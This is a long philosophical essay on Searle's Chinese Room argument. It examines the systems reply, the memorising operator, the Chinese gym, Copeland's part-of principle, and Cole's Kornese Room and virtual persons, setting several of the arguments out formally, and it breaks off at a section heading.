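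Searle has changed the wording of the premise over the years. In 1980 he claimed that Schank's computer understands nothing because it has nothing more than he has in the room. In a 1999 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". He also changed the conclusion, writing that no digital computer understands Chinese "solely on that basis", meaning on the basis of running the program.

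The words "qua computer" and "solely" make the later version much easier to defend. If a wet match doesn't light when someone strikes it, then striking a match isn't sufficient to light it, and no match lights solely because someone struck it. The match must also be dry, and there must be oxygen. But other matches in the box might still light when struck. Similarly, if the runner of the program is what is supposed to understand, an operator who runs it without understanding shows that no computer understands solely because it runs the program. A particular computer running the program might still understand, because it might have something else that contributes.

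Searle accepted this in 1990. Real computers give off heat and make a humming noise, and he saw no logically compelling reason why they couldn't give off consciousness too. He thought the idea scientifically out of the question, but he said that the Chinese Room was never supposed to refute it. Any consciousness of this kind would come from the machine's physical features, which don't matter according to Strong AI. His position is consistent, but it means that his sweeping 1980 verdict on Schank's computer also needs the claim that nothing in the computer's circuits makes up for what the operator lacks. That claim is surely true of a 1970s computer running SAM, but the thought experiment doesn't establish it.

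Another difficulty is that the premise covers only what the computer has and the man lacks. The man might also have something the computer lacks, and this could make a difference. A bucket full of sand has everything an empty bucket has, plus the sand, but it holds less water. Cole's encyclopedia entry points out, for example, that the operator understands the English instructions he follows, while a computer "follows" its program only in some sense of the word. Nothing in the computer reads and understands the instructions. Boden made the related point that the operator is a conscious agent and a computer's processor isn't.

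These differences give Searle less support than they first seem to. He could argue that if even an intelligent adult who understands every instruction can't get any Chinese out of the program, a machine that understands nothing to begin with should have less chance. This would be a strong argument if the operator were trying to learn Chinese from the rule book, because intelligence helps people learn languages. But Strong AI claims that understanding consists in running the program, not that whoever follows the program will work out what the symbols mean. On that view, the operator's intelligence helps him only to follow the rules accurately.

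The operator's consciousness also affects the evidence. Before he entered the room, he was already a person with his own memories and no knowledge of Chinese, and he is the one who answers when we ask in English whether he understands Chinese. A computer contains no such person before it runs the program, so we have no one who exists independently of the program to ask the same question about.

Searle does have an effective answer to anyone who holds the strong thesis. If the program is enough for understanding no matter what runs it, then a conscious mind in the thing that runs it can't prevent understanding. A defender of Strong AI who says that the man's own mind invalidates the experiment has admitted that what runs the program matters. Searle doesn't have to prove parity against this opponent, who has already granted it. Someone who claims only that the program produces understanding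 in something hasn't granted parity, and can say that the program produces understanding in the room too, but not in the man.

The premise is also vague about which thing in the room corresponds to the computer. *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, a short attack on the argument, objects that Searle, unlike a computer running the program, doesn't have the program. It proposes a test in which the rules are taken out of the room. Searle is the same as before, but the room no longer answers questions in Chinese. A defender could reply that Searle does have the program, because it is on the desk and he is following it. That is true, but it only brings back the difficulty about "runs" in another form.

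The room can be compared with a computer in several ways. The operator resembles the processor quite closely, but this comparison shows only that the processor doesn't understand Chinese, and almost nobody thinks it does. The whole room resembles the whole computer, but to use this comparison Searle would first have to show that the whole room doesn't understand. To conclude from the operator's ignorance alone that the computer doesn't understand, he has to compare the operator with the whole computer. This resemblance is the weakest, because the computer contains the program and the data, while the operator has them on a shelf. Searle thinks that where they are stored makes no difference, and he later has the operator memorise them.

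### Neural networks and the Chinese gym

By 1990 many researchers had turned to a different kind of machine, the neural network, which consists of many simple connected units. In the simplest kind, each unit is either on or off, and each connection has a numerical weight. Copeland gives the example of a unit that receives connections of weight 1, 2 and 3 from three others. If all three are on, its total input is 6, and it turns on if that total reaches its threshold. Weights can also be negative, and changing the 2 to −2 would reduce the total to 2. Instead of writing rules for the network, its trainers show it examples, compare its output with the output they want, and adjust the weights a little at a time, often over hundreds of rounds.

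The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that neural networks might escape Searle's argument because they work more like brains. Searle replied with two new arguments. In one, the Chinese gym, English speakers in a hall do the work of a network's units and connections. Searle says that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means, even if it answers Chinese questions correctly.

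Copeland describes how this might work. The players hand one another plastic tokens, green for a positive connection and red for a negative one, and the number of tokens represents the weight. Each player has a list of who gets tokens and how many. During training, a trainer shouts changes and the players correct their lists.

The three-line argument worked for the original room because one person ran the whole program without understanding Chinese, and so was an exception to the claim that whatever runs the program understands. In the gym, nobody runs the whole program. Restrepo points out that no single person is even a candidate for being the computer in a similar case, where the population of China simulates a brain by telephone. Only the gym runs the program, so the exception would have to be the gym. Searle can't infer from the players' ignorance that the gym understands nothing without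 relying on the part-whole fallacy.

His other argument doesn't use the gym. A serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, though it takes the steps one after another. The man in the room works serially, and in this sense he is equivalent to both kinds of machine. So if he doesn't understand Chinese solely by doing the computations, Searle says, "neither do they". In Copeland's reconstruction, the man can simulate any network that supposedly understands Chinese, but simulating it won't make him understand Chinese, so the network doesn't understand Chinese either.

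Copeland then points out that Searle has warned people against reasoning of this kind for years. In the same *Scientific American* article, Searle says that a simulation of burning petrol won't run a car and that a program that simulates digestion won't digest a pizza. His rule is that you can't argue like this:

- A simulates B.
- B can do a certain thing.
- So A can do it.

The argument about networks is the same argument turned round:

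- A simulates B.
- A can't do a certain thing.
- So B can't do it.

These two patterns are valid or invalid together, because the same case is a counterexample to both. The program simulates a stomach, and the stomach digests pizza, but the program doesn't. This refutes the first pattern, as Searle intended, but it also refutes the second, under which the program's failure to digest pizza would imply that stomachs can't digest it either. So if Searle's warnings are right, his argument from the man to the network is invalid. Copeland finds the same fault in the last step of the gym argument, which goes from the gym to the network it simulates.

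Copeland doesn't bring this charge against the original Chinese Room, because the man and his papers are a machine that manipulates symbols, not a simulation of one. He thinks Searle went wrong by assuming that networks differ from ordinary computers only in doing many things at once. In Copeland's view, most networks don't manipulate symbols at all.

Searle could reply that a simulated addition, unlike a simulated storm, is the real thing, so someone who thinks that understanding is a computation should expect a simulation of it to be real too. Copeland accepts a version of this reply, on which a sufficiently exact simulation of a computational process is that process. So if an exact simulation of a network doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the network. But he denies that the gym could contain an exact simulation. A network able to converse in Chinese might have as many as a thousand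 million million connections, and he says he has no firm intuitions about a world in which people with pockets full of tokens could keep up with that.

Copeland's complaint about numbers is weaker than his demand for exactness, because the original room is a fantasy too, and he let Joe Soap produce his answers in minutes instead of months. The demand for exactness is more serious because Searle's equivalence between serial and parallel machines concerns only which functions they can compute. It leaves open whether they go through the same process, as with the two ways of multiplying 17 by 6, and only a simulation that went through the same process would be exact enough. Sprevak's doubt about whether one person can run every program is especially relevant here.

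Searle makes a stronger point when he notes that people usually ran their networks on ordinary serial computers. Such a computer follows a program step by step, and an operator could follow the same program by hand. He would then be running the program himself, not simulating the machine from a distance, so Copeland's charge about simulation would not apply. Searle would be back to his original argument and the question of what follows from the operator's ignorance.

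The Churchlands had also suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of the players had, as a brain has features that none of its neurons have. Searle replied that this was "of course, a possibility", but that it would have nothing to do with computation. He therefore allowed that the gym might have a mind even though no one in it understood Chinese, and denied only that the computation could be responsible for it. But he had devised the gym to decide whether computation can be responsible for a mind.

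## If the operator memorises the whole system

Searle answered the systems reply by having the operator memorise the rules and the stored Chinese symbols and do all the calculations in his head, so that no part of the system is outside him. The operator can even leave the room and work outdoors. When people hand him questions in Chinese, he writes answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it "is just a part of him".

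Once the operator memorises the whole system, two objections to the argument no longer apply. The first is that the understanding belongs to the operator together with his books and papers, which he no longer uses. The second follows Rey in calling the operator a mere processor because most of the program's states are on paper, but those states are now in his memory.

Memorising the system also reverses the direction of Searle's reasoning. In the room, the operator was part of a larger system, and Searle seemed to infer that the system didn't understand Chinese because the operator didn't. Once the operator has memorised the system, it is part of him, and Searle infers that it doesn't understand Chinese because he doesn't. The company that sells pyjamas to Korea although its cleaner doesn't, and the brain that understands although its neurons don't, are objections only to the first inference,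 because both are wholes that can do things their parts can't. To defend the second, Searle has to show that no part of the operator can understand Chinese if the operator himself doesn't.

### The argument with its missing premises

Copeland finds two bridging premises in Searle's answer. One is that the system is part of the operator. The other, which Copeland calls the part-of principle, is that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it.

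Write P(y, x) for "y is part of x", and keep U(x) for "x understands Chinese through the running of the program". The argument then runs:

1. The operator doesn't understand Chinese: ¬U(o).
2. The system is part of the operator: P(s, o).
3. If something doesn't understand Chinese, no part of it does: ∀x ∀y ((P(y, x) ∧ ¬U(x)) → ¬U(y)).
4. So if the system is part of the operator, and the operator doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. This is line 3 with the operator as x and the system as y.
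5. So the system doesn't understand Chinese: ¬U(s). This follows from lines 1, 2 and 4.

This argument is valid. The earlier countermodel, an imaginary world in which the system understands and the operator doesn't, no longer works. If we add that the system is part of the operator, line 3 is false in that world, and a countermodel needs all the premises to be true.

Line 3 applies the part-of principle, which covers every ability, to understanding Chinese. The principle is about what people *can't* do, while line 1 is about what the operator *doesn't* do. This difference doesn't affect the argument, because Searle claims that no amount of running the program would make the operator understand Chinese.

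The conclusion concerns only the internalised system. To extend it to the original room, Searle also has to assume that if the system understood Chinese while the rules were on paper, it would still understand Chinese after the operator memorised them. That assumption seems safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a later idea of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook. If a notebook can serve as memory, someone who learns its contents by heart shouldn't lose any ability by doing so.

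An operator who memorises the whole system is not identical to it, though people sometimes describe him as being the system. He existed before he learned the program, and he would survive forgetting it, while the system would not. He can also answer questions in English about his childhood without using the program. If he and the system were identical, the system would fail to understand whatever he failed to understand, and the argument would need no principle about parts. Since they are not, Searle was wise to call the system a part of the operator.

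### Theorems in the cellar

The part-of principle is that you can do whatever a part of you can do. Searle doesn't argue for it, but it has some appeal. If your stomach can digest pizza, you can digest pizza. But your hand can fit inside a large jar, and you can't.

A defender will object that jars have nothing to do with minds, so Copeland offers a case that involves one. He imagines AI researchers who believe that the way to superhuman intelligence is to run programs on human brain tissue. They kidnap a man, wire his head to a keyboard and a screen, and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex. The cortex has enough spare capacity that he loses none of his faculties.

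The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. One such theorem is that if it is raining now, it will always be true that it once rained. The researchers type in formulas, and the proofs appear on the screen. The captive watches without understanding any of it. He can't prove the theorems, but a part of him can, so the part-of principle is false.

Searle could reply that the captive *can* now prove theorems, since a part of him can. Copeland thinks this reply would undermine Searle's own argument. The captive honestly denies that he can do the proofs, so if he can do them, an honest denial doesn't settle what a person can do. But the operator's honest denial is Searle's main evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese. So either the captive can't prove the theorems and the part-of principle is false, or he can and the operator may understand Chinese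 without knowing it.

Searle could try to answer this by treating proving and understanding differently. Perhaps someone could prove theorems without being aware of it, just as people digest food, but it is hard to see how anyone could understand a story while finding every word of it meaningless. Searle could then accept that the captive proves the theorems and still believe the operator who says he doesn't understand. But he would no longer be defending the principle for abilities in general, and he would have to explain why it holds for understanding.

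### A principle about understanding alone

Suppose the principle is only that if a person doesn't understand a language, no part of that person does. This is enough for line 3, so the argument is still valid. The captive is also no longer a clear counterexample, because Searle can say that the patch of cortex proves theorems the way an adding machine adds, without understanding.

Copeland doubts that this restriction helps. He thinks the part-of principle fails whenever a subsystem of a person can do something and sends its output straight to the outside world, and he sees no reason why this couldn't happen with any mental ability. He imagines the researchers getting the captive's liver to work as a brain while it stays where it is, with its own input and output channels.

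Searle won't accept that the liver understands anything if it is only running a program. But he does accept that something with the same causal powers as a brain would understand, even if its chemistry were different. If the liver had those powers and learned Chinese, then by Searle's own standards it would understand Chinese, while the man around it, who hears none of its conversations, would not.

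A defender might say that a liver that understands things the man doesn't is no longer part of him. That may be right, but then we can't know that the memorised system is part of the operator until we know that it doesn't understand Chinese. Searle needs the premise about parts to show that it doesn't.

Searle can't argue that the system fails to understand Chinese because it is only part of a person and only whole persons understand anything. He told Dennett that he is quite happy to say that his brain understands English. The argument would also make the thought experiment unnecessary. If only whole persons understand, then no part of a fluent Chinese speaker understands Chinese either, so the system would fail to understand Chinese whether or not the operator understood it.

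That remark does help explain why the principle is attractive. Searle understands whatever his brain understands, because the same brain controls what he says, remembers and does. If he reads in English that the tree behind him is on fire, he moves. So a much more plausible principle is that if a part of a person works together with the rest of them in this way, and that part understands a language, then the person does too.

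The memorised system doesn't work together with the rest of the operator in this way. If someone hands the operator a note in Chinese about the burning tree, he will write an alarmed reply in Chinese and stay where he is. The more plausible principle is probably true, but it doesn't apply to the operator, so Searle can't rely on it.

### Is the system really a part of him?

Searle calls the system a part of the operator because there is nothing in it that isn't in him. He gave the same reason in his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. But one thing can contain everything in another without gaining its abilities. If a man swallows a ticking watch, everything in the watch is in him, and the watch keeps time, but he is no better at telling the time.

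Searle could fairly object that the rules belong to the operator more intimately than that, because he has learned them and recalls and applies them himself, which makes them part of what he knows. In the systems reply, however, understanding belongs to the whole process of applying the rules, with the data and intermediate results changing at every step. That process is more like something the operator does than something he has. Similarly, a pianist's performance of a sonata she knows by heart is not part of her in the way her hand is, and the performance can be sad even when she is not.

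John Haugeland made a related objection in 2002, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Searle had set out to imagine his own mind working as minds would if Strong AI were true. According to Haugeland, in the memorising case Searle instead imagines consciously carrying out, in his own mind, the operations that are in theory "sufficient to implement another mind", meaning that carrying them out would produce that mind. The operator's own mind still works as it always did, and he uses it to run the program.

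If Haugeland is right, the theory doesn't imply that the operator would understand Chinese, so his failure to understand it is no evidence against the theory. Haugeland's objection helps only those who hold that running the program brings about understanding in something. Others hold that whatever runs the program understands. Their view does imply that the operator would understand Chinese, and the memorising case tests it better than the room did, because no one can object that he lacks the program's memory.

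In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger zinbiel compares the memorised program with an emulator, software that lets one computer behave like another. A Windows PC can run an imitation Android phone. Everything in the imitation phone is stored on the PC, but a friend's number saved on the phone won't appear in the PC's own address book. Similarly, zinbiel thinks the operator could hold the whole program in his head without it becoming part of how he thinks.

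The comparison helps show how two sets of information can share one machine and stay separate, but it gives no reason to think that either involves understanding. Searle can also reply that the operator seems to be the only one present, whether we call the system a part of him or something he does. That reply depends on a premise about who is present, not on one about parts and wholes.

### Squiggles and squoggles

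Searle also discussed a reply from some defenders of AI, who granted that the memorising operator doesn't understand Chinese as a native speaker does, because he doesn't know that the story is about restaurants and hamburgers. But they held that the man "as a formal symbol manipulation system" does understand it. On this view he contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and the two have little to do with each other.

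Searle replies that the English and Chinese subsystems are "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, and that someone is asking it questions, which it answers by drawing inferences from the story. The Chinese subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". Symbols come in, the rules determine what happens to them, and other symbols go out. This subsystem understands no more Chinese than the man did in the first place, so dividing him into subsystems achieves nothing. Searle adds that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, not a rival to it, and shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

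If Searle could establish this description, he wouldn't need the part-of principle. He could conclude that the Chinese subsystem doesn't understand Chinese, without first asking whether the man does.

But the operator is the one who knows that squoggle comes after squiggle, because he reads the shapes and remembers the English rule about them. Searle's account of what the Chinese subsystem knows seems to describe what the operator knows while he is working on the Chinese. If there is a subsystem with knowledge of its own, the natural way to find out what it knows is to ask it questions in Chinese, and it will answer that hamburgers contain beef. Searle is right that such answers don't prove that it understands, but his only other way to find out what it knows is to infer it from the operator. So, as a step in a proof, his description either relies on the part-of principle again or assumes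 the conclusion.

Searle's claim that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one doesn't change this. The Chinese answers depend on the operator's English, because he needed it to learn the rules. But someone who works Turing's paper machine also needs English to follow the instructions, and the moves he writes down can still be good chess.

The comparison between the two subsystems has more force as a challenge. The operator's English is connected to his memories, his plans and what he sees, while his Chinese is connected to none of them. Anyone who says that the Chinese subsystem understands needs to explain why these differences don't matter. Pointing to the quality of its answers isn't enough, because Searle has questioned whether good answers show understanding. He also thought that, by this standard of evidence, stomachs would count as minds.

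By 1982 Searle was using the memorising case somewhat differently. In *The New York Review of Books* he offered it as a way to *see* that the system can't attach meaning to the Chinese symbols. The case then illustrates a general claim about symbols and meaning. Searle doesn't need the operator if that claim is true, and adding the operator gives no further reason to believe it.

### Harnad's defence and Damper's complaint

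Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply in 1989 and again in 2002. Damper reports that Harnad considered the outdoor version "decisive". Harnad thought that critics who had first credited the man and his papers with understanding made things worse by now crediting "a different configuration of parts of Searle". He called such ideas ad hoc, meaning that nobody would propose them except to save a theory.

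Harnad has a point, since nobody had any reason to look for a second understander inside the operator before Searle had the operator memorise the system. But he also wrote that speculations like these "show only that the CRA [Chinese Room argument] is not a proof". Damper suspects that Searle's opponents would heartily agree. Harnad's remark is a large concession on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, because a counterexample shows that an argument is invalid whatever the reason for proposing it.

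Damper also criticises Copeland's story of the kidnapped man, calling it "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". He sides with the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who held that thought experiments are useful in physics but not in the philosophy of mind, where they take us too far from reality. He applies the same standard to Searle. He argues that someone who had memorised a program good enough to pass for a native speaker would be so unlike us that we can't know what his experience would be like, any more than we know what it is like to be a bat.

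This complaint doesn't help Searle much. If he means the part-of principle to hold in every possible case, one counterexample refutes it, however far-fetched. If he means it only as a generalisation about actual people, the kidnapped man doesn't refute it, but then Searle can't rely on it for an operator who has memorised an entire Chinese-speaking program, because nobody like that has ever existed either.

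Copeland also gives an everyday example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out in 2002 that modules in our brains solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics, when we catch cricket balls. Most cricketers couldn't solve a tensor equation on paper. But the brain may only be doing something that a mathematician could describe with these equations, and Searle would surely prefer that description.

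### Can the operator be wrong about himself?

Almost everyone so far has granted that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. Copeland notes that Searle relies heavily on the operator's word for this, which assumes that the operator can't be mistaken when he says he doesn't understand the symbols. Copeland calls this assumption the incorrigibility thesis, and says that Searle gives no support for it or for the part-of principle.

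Searle probably doesn't need to claim that people are never wrong about themselves. They often are, but seldom about whether they can read Chinese. The operator's failures also support his claim that he doesn't understand Chinese. He can't translate the stories into English or point to a hamburger when someone shows him the Chinese word for it.

The operator's testimony is much less useful as evidence about the program. zinbiel imagines asking "Do you know what we've been discussing?" in both languages. The operator says in English that he has no idea, but the answer in Chinese is "Of course I know." He answers in English from his own memory, without consulting the program, so his "no" is a report on himself. In another of zinbiel's examples, the operator in the room has brain damage and remembers only the last rule he followed. The Chinese answers are as good as ever, but nobody would rely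 on him to judge whether anything understood them.

A few critics doubt the operator's report that he himself does not understand Chinese. According to Damper, Cole wrote in 1984 that it is not clear that the operator fails to understand, though by 1991 Cole accepted that the operator does fail. Restrepo goes further and holds that the operator does understand Chinese. Schank's collaborator Robert Abelson asked in 1980 when a person stops merely manipulating rules and starts really understanding. Damper's example of the multiplication tables draws partly on Abelson's question.

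The computer scientist Hector Levesque has worked out a similar idea in detail. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), imagines a "Summation Room", where a man who doesn't know how to add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back their sums. He might have either of two books:

- One book is a giant table that lists the answer to every possible problem. Someone who looked up the sums in it wouldn't be adding. But it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so no such book could exist.
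- The other is a pamphlet. It contains a small table for pairs of single digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Anyone could memorise it.

Levesque claims that a man who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't realise that the symbols are numbers. If so, he could honestly say that he can't add and be wrong. Levesque then argues that if we can't fake even these sums with a book of manageable size, we can't fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese. Any book that worked would teach Chinese to whoever memorised it. Searle's argument would then be valid but unsound, because the premise that the operator doesn't understand Chinese would be false.

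We would say the man with the pamphlet adds, but it is less clear whether he understands addition. If he doesn't know that the symbols stand for numbers, he can't use his new skill to find out how many apples there are in two baskets. In that case he looks rather like Searle's operator, who produces perfect Chinese without knowing that it is about hamburgers. Levesque says at the outset that he won't distinguish between knowing how to speak a language and understanding what people say in it, but Searle's argument depends on that distinction.

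The man with the pamphlet also differs from Copeland's captive, who only watches while a patch of his cortex does the proofs. The man with the pamphlet carries out every step himself, as the operator does. This suggests a better bridging premise for Searle than the part-of principle, namely that if one person carries out every step, any understanding that results must be his. Neither the captive nor the man who swallowed the watch is a counterexample to this premise.

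The premise sounds right because we credit people with what they do, such as adding or translating, even if they don't realise they are doing it. If understanding works the same way, the operator might understand Chinese without realising it, and Searle can't rely on the operator's denial. If understanding is different, because nobody can understand a story while finding it meaningless, the denial is good evidence that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. But then the comparison with adding no longer supports the premise, and Searle needs another reason to think that any understanding would have to be the operator's.

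## The missing premise that no other mind is present

The simplest reason to think that any understanding would have to be the operator's is that he is alone. Searle puts one man in a room full of paper, and nobody else comes in. David Cole argued in 1991 that the argument needs the premise that there is no other mind, and the story shows only that the operator is alone at the start. If a woman alone in a locked room gives birth, there are then two people in the room although nobody has come in. People who think that running a program can create a mind think that something comparable happens in the Chinese Room, so the fact that nobody else comes in won't persuade them that the operator stays alone.

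*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin 1989) had already made much the same diagnosis. Other philosophers had attacked computational theories of mind by imagining a computer made of windmills or old beer cans, and trusting readers to find it absurd that such a thing could have a mind. Maudlin gives that strategy no weight, because he finds it just as hard to see how impulses in neurons could produce a toothache as how pulses of water in pipes could. Searle's example differs in using a man, who is exactly the kind of thing that understands. But Searle "simply presupposes", in Maudlin's words, that any understanding produced by shuffling the cards would belong to the same self as the man's ordinary thoughts. Because that self doesn't come to understand Chinese, Searle concludes that nothing does.

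### The argument with the premise added

With U(x) and *o* as before, write M(x) for "x is a mind that is present in the room at some time while the program runs". The argument is then:

1. The operator doesn't understand Chinese: ¬U(o).
2. No mind other than the operator is present: ∀x (M(x) → x = o).
3. Whatever understands Chinese through the running of the program is a mind present in the room: ∀x (U(x) → M(x)).
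4. So nothing understands Chinese through the running of the program: ¬∃x U(x).

To see that this is valid, suppose that something understands Chinese in this way, and call it *a*. By line 3, *a* is a mind in the room, so by line 2, *a* is the operator. But by line 1, the operator doesn't understand Chinese, so no such *a* exists.

Line 2 is the no-other-mind premise. It helps Searle more than the part-of principle, which helps only if the thing that understands is part of the operator. It applies whether the rules are on a shelf or in the operator's head, and it rules out understanding by both the system and any virtual person. Searle can also use it against the weaker thesis that running the right program brings about understanding in *something*. If the operator can run any program that anybody proposes, and nothing in the room ever understands Chinese as a result, that thesis is false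 too.

Few people dispute line 3, though some have suggested that understanding might go on inside the operator without being in anybody's mind, as many unconscious processes do. Harnad mentions this idea in Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992), *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, an email debate among four researchers, and answers that only a being capable of conscious understanding can understand something unconsciously. Most critics wouldn't want to rely on the idea anyway, because they think somebody or something does the understanding.

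Line 2 is much more controversial. Someone who holds the weaker thesis, and agrees that the operator runs the program without understanding Chinese, must conclude that something else in the room understands it. The no-other-mind premise denies that. This alone doesn't make the argument question-begging, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject one of its premises. The same is true of the argument "Only carp could survive in this pond, and there are no carp in it, so there are no fish in it." Someone who believes the pond contains trout will reject the first premise. But a biologist could support that premise by measuring the oxygen in the water, without first finding out whether there are any trout. Searle needs a similarly independent reason to believe the operator is the only mind in the room.

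### A room that answers in Chinese and Korean

Cole tried to show that the operator is the wrong person to ask about. He imagined the operator running a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, in what he called the Kornese Room. *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (Rapaport 1990), a set of comments on Cole's paper, suggests how the program might be built. It identifies the language of each message and jumps to one of two branches, which have separate stores of knowledge and exchange no information.

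The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions, and the Korean answers express an incompatible set. When asked in Korean whether it knows Chinese, the room replies that it doesn't. From these answers, the people outside would think they were writing to two individuals.

Let *c* be the person, if any, who understands the Chinese questions, and let *k* be the person, if any, who understands the Korean ones. In Rapaport's reconstruction, Cole's argument goes like this:

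1. *c* and *k* are different people: c ≠ k.
2. *c* is the operator if and only if *k* is: c = o ↔ k = o.
3. So either both of them are the operator or neither is. This follows from line 2.
4. They can't both be the operator. If c = o and k = o, then c = k, which contradicts line 1.
5. So neither of them is the operator: c ≠ o and k ≠ o.

Line 4 uses the transitivity of identity, the principle that if two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other. The argument for line 1 is that *c* and *k* would have incompatible properties. For example, one would know Korean and the other would not. Line 2 is plausible because the operator does the same job for both languages, so any reason to identify him with one person would be an equally good reason to identify him with the other.

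Line 1 is probably the weakest point, because one person can have divided memories. Rapaport says that if the branches shared enough information, such as what a camera saw, the system would probably work out that it knew both languages. If they shared nothing, he accepts that there would be two minds for all practical purposes. The number of minds would then depend on how the programmers had arranged the data, and the operator could do the same work without noticing any difference.

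A defender of Searle might object that the original room has only one language, so nothing in it corresponds to *k*. But suppose the programmers add the Korean branch partway through a long correspondence in Chinese. If the Chinese correspondent had been the operator until then, it would be strange if adding an unconnected set of rules turned the correspondent into someone else.

Cole also has a simpler argument. A new operator could replace the first halfway through the conversation without the people outside noticing. If the person they are writing to was the first operator, that person has left, but the replies still express the same memories and opinions.

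He also complains that Searle says little about the conversation. Schank's programs only answered questions in the third person, but people would ask a program that could talk about anything "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole argues that the answers plainly wouldn't be the operator's, because they wouldn't give his height or his breakfast, and none of his traits except his industriousness would affect them.

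### The person, if any

Cole hasn't shown that anybody in the room understands Chinese or Korean. A detective may prove that the burglar, if there was one, wasn't the caretaker, and still not know whether there was a burglary. Rapaport points out that the Kornese Room argument shows only that there would be at most two minds, and that other arguments are needed to show that there are any.

The claim that whoever understands Chinese is someone other than the operator can be written as ∀x (U(x) → x ≠ o). This is equivalent to ¬U(o), so it adds nothing to Searle's premise that the operator doesn't understand. Searle can accept it and still hold that nobody else is present. If nothing in the room understands Chinese, then "whatever understands is the operator" and "whatever understands is someone else" are both true, because a counterexample to either would have to be something that understands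 Chinese.

Cole means something stronger, that if there *were* any understanding of Chinese, it *would* be someone else's and not the man's. His examples support this claim. If he is right, we can't defend the no-other-mind premise in one natural way, by saying that we checked the only mind that could have understood Chinese and found that it doesn't.

Searle could reply to the point about breakfast that the Chinese answers belong to the programmers, not the operator. When a recorded voice at a railway station apologises for a delay, the apology isn't the loudspeaker's, and nobody infers that there is an extra person inside it. This reply is good if the programmers wrote the answers in advance, but less convincing if the program produces answers they never thought of, as a chess program can find moves that its programmers would have missed. Still, if neither the operator nor the programmers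 thought of an answer, it doesn't follow that someone else did.

### Virtual machines and virtual persons

Cole calls the possible Chinese speaker a "virtual person", an idea he models on the virtual machines of computer science. A virtual machine is a computer that exists because another computer runs a program that imitates it. In Cole's example, software makes a computer with an Intel 8088 processor behave as though it had a Z80, a processor with a different set of instructions.

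Programmers often stack such machines. Rapaport describes CASSIE, a program he and his colleagues designed to model someone who uses language. CASSIE was written in a system called SNePS, which was written in the programming language Lisp. On one of their computers, software translated the Lisp into C and then into the machine's own code. Each layer except the last is a machine only in the sense that the layer below behaves as one.

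The comparison helps Cole because it shows that something can depend completely on a physical machine without being that machine. The imitation Z80 stops when the Intel computer stops, but it executes different instructions, and another computer could run it instead. Video game characters are a more familiar example. One console may run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and since the console can't be both clever and stupid, these can't be traits of the console.

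This is also why Cole thinks that the computer never understands. If an electronic computer replaces the operator in the Kornese Room argument, the same steps show that neither *c* nor *k* is the computer. Cole also rejects the systems reply, because the whole system is a single thing too, so *c* and *k* can't both be the system. In his view, people's minds aren't identical with the brains that realise them either.

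None of this shows that a mind is something a program can create. Harnad says that, until further notice, a "virtual mind" is just a set of symbols that people can interpret as if it had a mind, and he compares it to a simulated fire. The comparison with virtual machines clarifies Cole's claim, but it can't establish whether understanding is like addition, where the simulation is the real thing, or like fire, where it isn't.

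### If the virtual person understands, does the operator?

Rapaport also objects to Cole but, unlike Searle, believes that there is understanding in the room. He calls the Kornese Room argument valid but unsound, or at least badly expressed, because identity is the wrong relation to ask about. In his view, the operator *implements* the Chinese speaker, meaning that the operator's activity makes the speaker exist. One operator can implement two people without making them the same person.

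If implementing someone isn't being that person, then *c* is not the operator, as Cole says. Cole infers from this that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, but Rapaport holds that whatever the virtual person does, each machine underneath does too, down to the physical one, so the operator also understands Chinese.

Rapaport supports this with the example of a student who follows a complicated procedure on pairs of whole numbers. The procedure finds their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both exactly. She has never heard of greatest common divisors, but she is certainly computing them. In another example, a Korean scholar speaks eloquently about some plays without knowing that they are translations of Shakespeare. According to Rapaport, he understands Shakespeare without understanding that he does. In a third example, someone adds two numbers on a pocket calculator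 while also adding them mentally. This person is adding in two unconnected ways, much as the operator would understand English in one way and Chinese in another.

If Rapaport is right, the argument with the no-other-mind premise is still valid, but its first line is false. His examples don't quite show that the line is false, though. The student resembles the man with Levesque's pamphlet, who can add but may not understand addition. The scholar understands the plays and is ignorant only of who wrote them. The operator is in a worse position, because he doesn't know what any of the Chinese sentences mean.

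A machine also doesn't always have the features of whatever it implements, as the console with the stupid character shows. Rapaport recognises something similar when he compares running a program to acting. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't really kill anybody, but when Hamlet talks to Polonius, the actor really is talking to the man who plays Polonius. Some things carry over from the role to the actor and others don't, so Rapaport needs a reason to think that understanding carries over, as talking does.

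He was evidently unsure about this. The calculator example made him wonder whether the calculator really does the adding while he only pushes buttons, and he suggested that a *process*, meaning a running program, understands Chinese. In a letter to Cole that same month, he wrote that understanding is the process and that the machine is what understands. But he raised a good objection to virtual persons. Engineers can build any virtual machine as a physical one, so the line between the two is largely a matter of convention. If someone built a machine whose hardware was the Chinese program, would the virtual person become an actual machine that understands? Cole can reply that the person would still not be identical with the hardware, but then we learn little about who the person is from the word "virtual".

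### Two minds in one place

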